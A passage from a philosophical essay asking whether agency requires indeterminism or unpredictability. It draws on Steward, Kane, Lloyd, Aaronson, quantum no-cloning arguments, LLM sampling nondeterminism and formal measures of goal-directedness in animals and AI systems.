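Better experiments might show that people think of agents as settling things in Steward's sense, but Eagle doubts that this would establish that any such agents exist. Before Darwin, people thought of a well-adapted animal as one that someone had fitted to its surroundings. Many animals are well adapted, even though people were wrong about what that involved. Likewise, cats might act even if we are wrong to think that their actions are undetermined.

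Steward's view, which Levy discusses in the 2013 article *Are We Agents at All?*, does seem to put our agency in doubt. If agency requires indeterminism, and physicists might one day prove determinism, then they might also prove that nobody has ever done anything. Steward agrees that this would be absurd. She replies in part that physics alone cannot settle whether determinism is true, because determinism is a claim about every fact, including facts about stock market crashes and broken binoculars. She rejects the philosophical view that physics dictates all of these facts.

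In a 2023 interview with Stephen Law, she said that the laws of nature limit what she can do without determining what she does. We can predict where a billiard ball will roll, but only if nobody picks it up. Nobody can predict where a $100 bill will land in St Mark's Square, even if they know the wind. She thinks the world contains "little oases of predictability", and that it is a mistake to infer from these that everything is predictable in principle. This helps her explain why machines and cats might differ even though the same laws apply to both. Engineers work hard to make computer chips predictable, and nobody has done the same for a cat's brain. But our inability to predict where the $100 bill will land is compatible with determinism.

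Steward also accepts that physicists could prove determinism. If they did, she writes, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic, rather than conclude that there are no agents. That reaction is surely sensible, and it matches Eagle's prediction that people would go on describing themselves and other animals as agents. But it means she is more certain that cats act than that action requires indeterminism. Someone equally certain that a particular machine acts could respond in the same way to proof that it is deterministic, and Steward would need some other reason, such as the machine's lack of a body, to say he was wrong.

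## What randomness and unpredictability add

Making a deterministic machine indeterministic is easy. Companies sell devices that fire single photons at a half-silvered mirror and record which way each one goes, and on the Copenhagen interpretation nothing determines the result beforehand. If indeterminism were what a deterministic machine needed to act, adding such a device should help.

### Two robots

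Suppose two robots deliver medicines in a hospital and have the same parts, program and goals. Each one scores the available routes and takes the best, breaking ties with a random bit. The first robot computes its bits from a starting number, or seed, so they are only pseudo-random. The second gets its bits from a photon device.

Nobody could tell the robots apart by watching them. An engineer could do it only by repeatedly returning each robot, and the hospital around it, to the same earlier state. At a given tie, the first robot would take the same corridor every time, while the second would go east in about half the reruns and west in the rest.

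Suppose the second robot goes east. Its program, goals and reasoning were exactly the same in the reruns where it went west, so nothing about the robot explains why it went east this time. According to the luck objection, if a choice is undetermined until it happens, its outcome seems to be a matter of chance, which the agent doesn't control. The objection applies to people too, as we saw with Austin's putt.

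People have long hoped that chance could give them free will. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) recounts that Epicurus added an occasional swerve to the motion of atoms, partly to leave room for free will, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington welcomed quantum theory in 1928 for a similar reason. Lloyd thinks chance doesn't provide it. People who can't make up their minds sometimes toss a coin, but then the result of the toss determines the choice instead of them.

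Randomness can be useful when options are tied. If two routes both score 10, a robot can toss a coin between them without lowering its score, and the coin keeps it from getting stuck at the junction. If one route scored 10 and the other 2, the coin would give the robot an average of 6 when it could have had 10 every time. The robot is in control because it scores the routes and acts on the scores, and a robot that tosses a coin only to break ties does this as well as a deterministic one.

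### Kane's businesswoman and Mitchell's noise

Robert Kane, a leading libertarian about free will, replies to the luck objection that indeterminism matters mainly in what he calls self-forming actions, when someone is torn between two things she wants to do. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees a man attacking someone in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to her meeting. Kane thinks she is trying to make both choices at once, and that the conflict creates indeterminism in her brain, so nothing fixes in advance which effort will succeed. On his view, whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

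Kane compares the businesswoman to a man who brings his arm down on a glass table in a rage. If randomness in his nerves made it uncertain whether he would hit the table hard enough to break it, and it did break, he could hardly excuse himself by blaming chance. That seems right, but the man was trying to do only one thing. Since the businesswoman was trying to do two incompatible things, it still looks like luck that one effort succeeded and not the other.

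Even if Kane's reply works, it shows only that chance need not destroy control, not that agency needs chance. The first robot might too have two conflicting goals, such as delivering on time and stopping for patients who have fallen, and use a pseudo-random bit to choose between them when they are evenly matched. Whichever it chose, it would be pursuing one of its goals. Kane wants real indeterminism because he thinks people must be partly the source of their own characters to be ultimately responsible for what they do. He allows that Luther's character may have determined his refusal, as long as earlier undetermined choices had helped to form that character. So he doesn't deny that people can act when their actions are determined.

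The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives chance a more practical role. Neurons are noisy, so the same signal doesn't always produce the same response. Mitchell argues that organisms have evolved to use this noise. It can break a deadlock, lead an animal to try something new, or bring several ideas to mind, and the organism then selects among the results for its own reasons. He also thinks that if the physical details determined everything, the organism would have nothing left to do. This is close to the argument by Steward that Beebee answered.

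Mitchell is surely right that noise is useful, and engineers rely on it too. If the robot that learned to fetch a key had always taken the action with the best estimate so far, it might have kept collecting a small immediate reward and never learned what the key was for. Programmers often make such a learner occasionally try a random action. Pseudo-random numbers work well for this, because the learner only needs variety that doesn't depend on its current estimates.

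### What makes a fruit fly turn

It is also unclear how much of the variety in animal behaviour comes from noise. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues investigated this in fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007). They glued each fly to a small hook, suspended it inside a drum and measured its attempts to turn during 30 minutes of flight. For 13 flies, the drum was plain white and never moved, so nothing they saw could prompt a turn. Another 13 could rotate a drum with a single black stripe by trying to turn, and 13 more could do the same with an evenly patterned drum.

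The flies in the white drum still made sudden turns, at irregular intervals. Maye and colleagues first compared these intervals with a random process that has a constant average rate, but the flies had more long intervals than such a process produces. The researchers then let the rate vary at random, which produced a similar spread of intervals. But shuffling the flies' intervals destroyed a pattern in their sequence, while the order of intervals didn't matter in the random process. Finally, the researchers used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models gave better forecasts, as one would expect if the turns came from a system in which effects are not proportional to their causes.

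They concluded that noise can't be the only source of the variation. Some mechanism in the fly's brain seems to start turns according to largely deterministic but unstable rules, so tiny differences in its state soon lead to different behaviour. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses the data with measures of complexity and also reports low randomness in the flies that had no stimuli.

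Maye and colleagues say that their results refute "behavioral determinism", by which they mean the view that a fly's surroundings fix what it does. They stress that the process inside the fly may well be deterministic, so their claim doesn't support Steward, though it may sound as if it does. Nobody had a working model of the process inside the fly. The team tried a computer model with three linked generators, but its output either looked like a fly's or had the nonlinear pattern, never both. This kind of analysis also couldn't show whether the remaining noise was undetermined. Still, the experiment makes it harder to infer indeterminism from varied behaviour. A fly in unchanging surroundings may do different things because its internal state keeps changing, much as a pseudo-random generator's does when it produces different numbers.

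### Why an agent can't be purely quantum

The second robot is an ordinary computer with a quantum device attached. One might wonder whether a machine that was quantum through and through would have a better claim to agency. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that it would not be an agent at all. By "purely quantum" they mean that the system never undergoes the processes, such as constant interaction with its surroundings, that make large objects behave in the familiar classical way. They require that an agent be able to

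1. build a model of the world around it,
2. use the model to work out the likely results of different actions, and
3. reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, and thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. She must then do a similar calculation for the bus, using the same information about the world. A classical computer can do this easily because it can read the same memory repeatedly, which amounts to copying it.

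A purely quantum system can't, because of a result called the no-cloning theorem. A qubit, the simplest quantum memory, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a device copies |0⟩ correctly, giving |00⟩, and copies |1⟩ correctly, giving |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that the device must treat a combination as the sum of its parts. From α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it therefore produces

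α|00⟩ + β|11⟩,

whereas two true copies would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The two expressions agree only if α or β is zero. So the system can't copy an unknown state from its surroundings into a model, or copy the model to try out a second action.

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the surroundings contain as many identical copies as the system needs. The system can then meet the first two conditions, but linearity still prevents it from meeting the third. When its trial runs end in combinations of success and failure, it generally performs a mixture of the actions instead of the better one. Imperfect copying doesn't help much either. If a system makes two copies of an unknown qubit, each copy scores at most 5/6 for how well it matches the original, and this maximum falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A random guess scores 1/2 on average.

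The problem disappears if the system only has to copy states from a known set of clearly distinct ones, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩ but no combinations of them. It can then copy perfectly, but it is in effect a classical computer.

None of this counts against the second robot, since the photon device only breaks ties. Adlam and colleagues say their conditions are neutral about determinism, and they allow an agent's choices to be partly but not entirely random. Their conditions describe agents that deliberate, which excludes thermostats and probably frogs, so someone with a looser idea of agency could reject them. But the argument raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes quantum physics will explain how we choose. Kane, for example, thinks the effort of choosing produces random nudges while a person is still deliberating. Adlam and colleagues ask how someone already in a quantum combination of intending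 one thing and intending another could stop to consider a third.

### Determinism as an engineering detail

The AI agents of 2026 are a more practical test case, because engineers can choose how much randomness to give them. A language model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

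pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5. The software then samples, which means that it draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a token. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, so an engineer who resets the seed will get the same draws again. At a temperature of zero, the software doesn't draw a number at all and simply takes the token with the highest score.

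A model at temperature zero should therefore always give the same answer to the same prompt, as Porter expected in the experiment on moral dilemmas. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City", and more differences followed.

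The cause was rounding, which can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it can't store such a large number precisely enough to keep the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The server is still deterministic, since the same set of requests would always produce the same answers. In terms of the earlier definition, other people's requests are part of the input x, but the user can't see them.

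Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines are slower, though. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them.

Suppose an engineer installs the new routines overnight on a server that runs a coding agent. In the morning the agent looks for bugs just as it did before, by reading the code, running the tests and following up the failures. If the system was an agent before, it is hard to believe that more consistent rounding has stopped it from being one. Steward would agree, since she would call it a mover both before and after the change.

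The engineer could even replace the pseudo-random generator with a photon device. The system would then be strictly indeterministic, but it would be no better or worse at finding bugs. Even Steward shouldn't think this change makes the system an agent, because the photon, not the program, would determine which word came next.

### Unpredictable without being undetermined

The 80 answers about Feynman show that a deterministic system can be unpredictable to its users. Chaos is a more familiar cause of such unpredictability. If any error in measuring a system doubles every second, an error of one part in a billion will grow as large as the quantity measured in about 30 seconds, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten seconds.

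Prediction can also be difficult because there is no shortcut. Astronomers can use Kepler's laws to work out where Jupiter will be next year without following every molecule in it. Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through all its steps. He suspects that our brains are like this, and that this is why our wills appear free. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) cites a reply by Selmer Bringsjord, who pointed out that a will that appears free need not be free.

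Krumm and Müller think that what matters about a prediction is how it works, not how long it takes. In their example, a cook named John makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he has been thinking of his late wife, who was Canadian. The night before, scientists scanned John and his apartment in perfect detail and set a computer, locked in a safe, to simulate what he would do. A fast computer would finish before breakfast and a slow one some time afterwards, but surely that difference can't determine whether John chose freely.

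Krumm and Müller suggest that the important question is whether the computer had to go through something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If it did, the prediction hasn't bypassed those thoughts, and John can still regard them as the source of his choice. They call this property computational sourcehood. They conjecture that most computations have it, but they have neither proved this nor found a fully satisfactory way of stating it. There are exceptions, such as the table of replies that could replace McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses program.

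*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) ties agency to unpredictability much more closely. Azadi's theorem is that if an agent is autonomous, in a sense the paper defines, then for some property, no algorithm can always tell whether the agent and its environment will ever reach a state with that property. This is hard to apply to real machines. A laptop has finite memory, so if it is deterministic and its environment also has finitely many states, we could in principle answer any such question by running a copy of the whole system until it repeated a state. By this standard, no deterministic system with finitely many states is autonomous, however intelligently it behaves. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) is more cautious, since it starts from an independent account of agency and doesn't infer agency from the difficulty of a computation.

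### The contrary lamp and Lloyd's proof

A very simple deterministic machine can falsify any prediction entered into it. For example, a lamp could have two buttons, one for predicting that it will be on and the other for predicting that it will be off. Pressing the first turns the lamp off, and pressing the second turns it on, so every prediction entered is wrong. But someone who writes her real prediction on paper before pressing a button can be right every time.

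Lloyd uses a similar trick to prove something about decisions. His "deciders" are systems that answer yes or no to questions, and he gives each decider and each question a number. Suppose there were a method that could predict, within a time limit T, how any decider would answer any question within that limit. Leaving out some details about timing, the proof runs as follows:

1. We use the method to build a new decider, g. Asked question k, it predicts how decider k would answer question k, and gives the opposite answer.
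2. Since the method works within the time limit, so does g. It is therefore one of the deciders that the method should be able to predict.
3. We ask g the question whose number is g's own. It predicts its own answer, and then gives the opposite one.
4. The method has therefore made a false prediction, so no such method can exist.

So any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. If we remove the time limit, no general method exists. The proof doesn't depend on randomness, and it applies to deterministic deciders as well as random ones. Lloyd thinks this is why we feel free, since we usually can't find out what we will decide except by deciding. He argues that the same should be true of a smartphone's operating system, which could in principle simulate itself, but not of a thermostat, which is too simple to do so.

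The proof applies to methods meant to work for every decider and every question, so many particular decisions may still be easy to predict. Lloyd gives an example from a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife had lunch for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

### Aaronson's stronger kind of unpredictability

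In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) doesn't find results like Lloyd's very reassuring. They don't rule out Alice predicting what Bob will do, because she needs only a little more computing power than he has. Bob could defy her prediction if she told him, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. If her predictions were reliably right, Aaronson thinks, Bob would probably come to see himself very differently.

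Aaronson therefore looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability than ordinary chance. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can state the odds precisely, and nobody thinks this makes the atom free. He requires what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can reliably state even the odds. If a bug appears only when a random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely this will happen. She can't if the bug appears only when a user types 3456, because the user might need that very number.

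Neither of the hospital robots is free in Aaronson's sense. Someone with a complete copy of the first robot's state could predict what it would do in any situation, and someone with a copy of the second's could give the exact probability of each action. Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question whether people are any different. He explores the possibility, without claiming that it is true, that our brains amplify tiny quantum details dating back to the early universe, and that the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from learning those details without disturbing them.

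Aaronson accepts weak compatibilism, the view that a person can have free will in a world governed by impersonal laws. He does not accept strong compatibilism, which holds that she could have it even if someone actually built a machine that predicted all her choices, or gave exact odds where certainty was impossible. He asks why, if we could predict a system that well, we shouldn't admit that we fully understand how it works.

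We could admit that and still think the system acts. An engineer may understand exactly how a chess program compares its moves and picks one, but this doesn't show that the program never picked one. Aaronson's question is a much stronger objection to free will, his subject, than to agency, because people may want their choices to be beyond anyone else's complete understanding.

### When it pays to be unpredictable

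Some goals do require unpredictability. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each choose a side of a coin and reveal their choices at the same moment. Ann wins a penny from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins a penny from her if they don't. Suppose Ben shows heads with probability p on every turn, and Ann works out what p is. She should always show his likelier side, and will then win with probability

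max(p, 1 − p).

Ann's average gain is lowest when p is 1/2, so Ben's safest plan is to choose each side half the time, with no pattern. If p is 0.7, Ann gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies a round.

People find it hard to avoid patterns. Aaronson wrote a program that asked users to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and predicted each key from their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time. Someone who chose heads or tails the same way, betting a penny a round against the program, could expect to lose about 40 pennies per 100 rounds.

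The hospital robots would do better, because either could break even against such a program by using its random bits to choose. But the first robot would lose every round if an opponent discovered its seed and how it used it, while the second would still break even against an opponent who had copied everything inside it. Real randomness is therefore an advantage in this kind of game against a sufficiently well-informed opponent, but the first robot can play the game without it.

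Animals face similar contests. A male house fly chasing a female responds to her turns within about 30 milliseconds. If her turns were predictable, he could intercept her with much less effort. Maye and colleagues suggest that evolution has adjusted how variable a fly's behaviour is to suit the task. The female benefits from turning erratically, whereas the male has to follow her turns reliably.

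In other games, being predictable helps. If Ann and Ben both won a penny whenever their coins matched, their best strategy would be to agree on heads and always play it. The hospital nurses also want to know when the medicines will arrive. If being unpredictable were part of being an agent, Ann and Ben would become less like agents whenever they cooperated well.

### Must an agent be unpredictable?

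Some writers on AI connect free will with unpredictability. List cites papers by Krausová and Hazan and by Sanchis as examples, and he disagrees with both. As a counterexample, he says that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and so always orders something without alcohol at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but it is still his choice. They can predict it because they know his preferences, and they would expect a different order if those changed. Their success is evidence that he acts for reasons, so it would be odd to count it against his agency.

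It is hard to see why a man would do any less if his friends got to know him better and could predict not only his drink but also which book he would buy and how he would vote. Predicting everything he does may be very different from predicting his drink, and he might find it unsettling, as Bob would, but neither seems to be a reason to think he does less.

Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order even though he couldn't, but whether he acted in ordering lunch can't depend on which of them was predicting. Aaronson avoids this problem by asking what the best predictor allowed by physics could do. Requiring agents to be unpredictable even to that predictor would be far too demanding, though. Whether Kane's businesswoman acted when she stopped to help would then depend on whether her brain amplifies quantum details from the early universe.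 That is as hard to accept as the idea that proving determinism would show that nobody has ever acted.

So an agent need not be unpredictable. The contrary lamp and the radioactive atom show that unpredictability also isn't enough to make something an agent. Aaronson's stronger kind of unpredictability isn't enough either, because on his speculative picture a photon left over from the early universe might have it, and a photon doesn't act for reasons.

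We often learn more about an agent from the things we can predict about it than from its unpredictability. A nurse may not know which corridor a hospital robot will take to deliver medicine, especially if two are blocked and it has to find a way round. If she can still predict that the medicine will arrive, she has better evidence that the robot is pursuing a goal than any amount of erratic driving would give her.

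## Robust and flexible behaviour and how it is measured

A nurse who trusts a robot to deliver medicine even when two corridors are blocked is relying on it to be robust and flexible. A system is robust if it reaches the same goal despite disturbances. It is flexible if it can reach a goal by different means, or take up different goals, as circumstances change. Scientists and philosophers have used these ideas since the 1940s to explain what makes behaviour goal-directed, and more recently computer scientists have tried to measure robustness and flexibility.

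### Feedback and purpose

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Many scientists then avoided talking about purpose because doing so seemed to imply that a future result could cause present behaviour. The three men explained purpose in terms of negative feedback. A homing torpedo, for example, detects the difference between its heading and the direction of the target ship, and turns its rudder to reduce that difference. The present difference causes the turn, so no future event has to. They concluded that purpose in this sense doesn't conflict with determinism.

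Feedback also explains how purposeful movement can go wrong. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water when they try to lift it to their mouths, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. A machine that overcorrects swings back and forth in the same way. The 1943 paper also distinguished systems that predict from systems that don't. An amoeba moves towards where its target is now, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

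By this standard even a thermostat has a purpose. The account also has trouble with goals that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. The torpedo corrects its heading relative to an actual ship, but the cat has no mouse to adjust to. The cat would surely have pounced if a mouse had appeared, but that describes what it would do in other circumstances, not any feedback going on now.

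### Persistence and plasticity

In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff gave an account of goal-directed behaviour that depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a cat is chasing a bird and the bird hops. The cat sees the hop and changes its path. If the cat would still have reached the bird after many different hops, then the cat's path and the bird's position are, in Sommerhoff's term, directively correlated. The wider the range of hops the cat could have matched, the stronger the correlation. A cat that ran into the bird by chance would have missed it after almost any other hop.

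Ernest Nagel later described goal-directed systems as having plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and a persistent one keeps heading for the goal by correcting for disturbances. A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it and comes back if we push it aside. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow either to occur without the other. Pushing the marble up the side automatically creates the force that returns it, whereas somebody has to install a thermostat before cold weather will light a boiler.

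In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Jonathan Lee and Daniel McShea proposed that researchers measure persistence and plasticity instead of waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition. We might release the cat at many points in the garden and count how often it reaches the bird, then put obstacles in its way and count how often it recovers. These counts would make comparisons between animals much more precise. They couldn't replace Nagel's condition, though, because the marble would also score very well on both tests.

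### The wasp and the cricket

A famous story about the digger wasp *Sphex* seems to show how easily we can overestimate an animal's flexibility. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story popular among philosophers and cognitive scientists, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to follow a routine.

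In 2013 Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the retellings had left out an important part. Fabre reported a wasp that checked again and again, but when he tried the experiment on wasps from another colony, they seized the cricket and took it straight down after two or three interruptions. Later observers also had mixed results. The story is therefore poor evidence that wasps in general are rigid.

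The legend of the wasp is still a good guide to testing. After a single interruption, nobody could tell whether a wasp was running through a fixed routine or sensibly rechecking her burrow because something had disturbed her prey. An experimenter has to repeat the interruption, vary it and try other wasps. The wasp in the legend is very persistent, since she fetches the cricket back forty times, but she is not flexible about checking the burrow.

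### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system's movements. A device explanation is a table of reactions, which gives a response to each situation. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes a best step towards it. If we start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

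P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the movements we saw, and M_device is the same for the device explanations.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of square, there were 24 situations and 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, possible tables assigning a move to each situation. An agent had one of four goals, each a balloon of a different colour. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although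 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were higher in this run, at nearly 100,000 to one, because the longer route supplied more evidence and simple reactions explained it badly.

These results depend on which explanations are considered. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed to another looked like a device until the researchers included agents that could switch goals. A triangle that moved at random was given a 92% probability of being a device, although neither the device nor the agent explanations predicted its moves well. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, since it reflects what the observer already knows and assumes.

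One alternative is to drop the comparison and check only whether a system's physical workings are consistent with reading it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, as *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes. But a system may be consistent with many such readings, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this sort of test could detect any difference in principle between agents and non-agents.

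### Would it act differently?

The calculation also uses only what the system actually did. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider. The paper's test, as we saw with the miswired thermostat, is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

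Its main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse tries to go left or right. It gets where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of finding the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. It should also set off to the left if we leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese there. If the mouse changes its choice in both cases, it chooses a direction because of where that direction leads.

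A reinforcement learner whose training has finished will usually fail this test. Its responses no longer change, so it will act as before when the ice changes. The training process passes, because training on the new ice would have produced different responses. Likewise, a thermostat passes if we count its designers as part of the system. *Discovering Agents* concludes that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

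The coding agents of 2026 show that a system can be flexible after its training has ended. The weights of such an agent's language model don't change while it works. But if it reads in the documentation that a command now deletes files instead of listing them, it will probably stop using that command to list files. Its behaviour then changes because the effects of its action have changed, so by this test it has a good claim to be an agent.

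### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that gives a score instead of a yes or no. Like *Agents and Devices*, MEG builds on the intentional stance, scoring how well a goal predicts what a system does.

Suppose a mouse stands between two arms of a maze. Cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the mouse can smell which one has it. To model the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, we set its utility U to +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. This doesn't yet predict the mouse's behaviour, because it might want the cheese but be bad at finding it. We therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, we use the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal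 and its skill. This is called the maximum entropy prediction because entropy measures randomness. For a single choice, the predictions come from the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with each arm's utility as its score and a number β in place of 1/T. If β is 0, the formula predicts that the mouse will choose at random. As β increases, so does the predicted probability that the mouse will take the arm with the cheese.

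The score compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action in each situation, and π* is one of our predictions. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |D| is the number of options. For each decision, we take the logarithm of the probability that π* gave to the system's action and subtract the logarithm of the probability that a uniform random guess would have given it. We add up these differences, average the total over the system's behaviour, and keep the π* with the highest average. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

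The mouse makes one decision between two arms, so a blind guess gives each a probability of 1/2. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability q, whichever arm it is in, the best prediction is the one that also says q. The formula then reduces to

MEG = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, this is 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.28 bits. The best β is then ln 2, or about 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for the same case and get 0.19 for this mouse and 0.69 for a perfect one, which convert to 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

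| What the mouse does | Where the cheese is | How often it gets the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Either arm | 50% | 0 |
| Usually follows the smell | Either arm | 80% | 0.28 |
| Always follows the smell | Either arm | 100% | 1 |
| Always goes away from the smell | Either arm | 0% | 1 |
| Always turns left | Either arm | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns left | Always the left arm | 100% | 1 |

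The mouse that always follows the smell is deterministic, since what it smells determines what it does, and it gets the highest possible score. Any randomness in its choices would lower the score. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores just as well because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give a system like this second mouse a negative score if we preferred.

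The last two rows show why an experimenter has to move the cheese. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left gets a perfect score, just like one following the smell. Once the cheese can be in either arm, the habit succeeds only half the time and its score falls to 0. Even then, a mouse with a perfect score might have two habits, one for each smell. To rule that out, we could block an arm and open a longer way round, or change the ice.

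### What the score leaves out

MEG scores depend heavily on how many decisions a system makes, so using them to rank systems can mislead. A thermostat that checks the room once a minute makes 1,440 two-way decisions a day. If each decision is the only right one for keeping the room at the set temperature, the thermostat scores 1,440 bits. A chess program that makes 40 moves, each the single best of 30, scores about 196. This doesn't mean that the thermostat is seven times as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal, and a day of correct decisions can reasonably provide a lot of evidence.

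This interpretation also fits results from a small simulated world where a program had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square wide but 18.9 when it was four squares wide, since more policies do well when the target is easy to hit. When the method instead searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score hardly changed. The program always headed for the nearest squares, so it looked like a system with a narrower goal.

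The method has to limit which goals it considers, because any deterministic system scores perfectly on the goal of doing exactly what it does. A language model, for example, scores perfectly on the goal of producing exactly the text it produces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about the system's surroundings, such as where the cheese ends up, rather than about its own outputs.

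Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure goes wrong when there is no cheese in the maze. Nothing the mouse does then affects whether it gets any, so a thorough search and aimless wandering both score 0. This is the same problem as Scheffler's empty mousehole, and the same reply seems to work, because we can put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues also say that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

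### Do language models use their abilities?

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell or may not care much about cheese, and MEG doesn't distinguish these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result),

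where each result is an average. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives towers that average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and it actually averages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model with little ability can still score 1 by doing its best.

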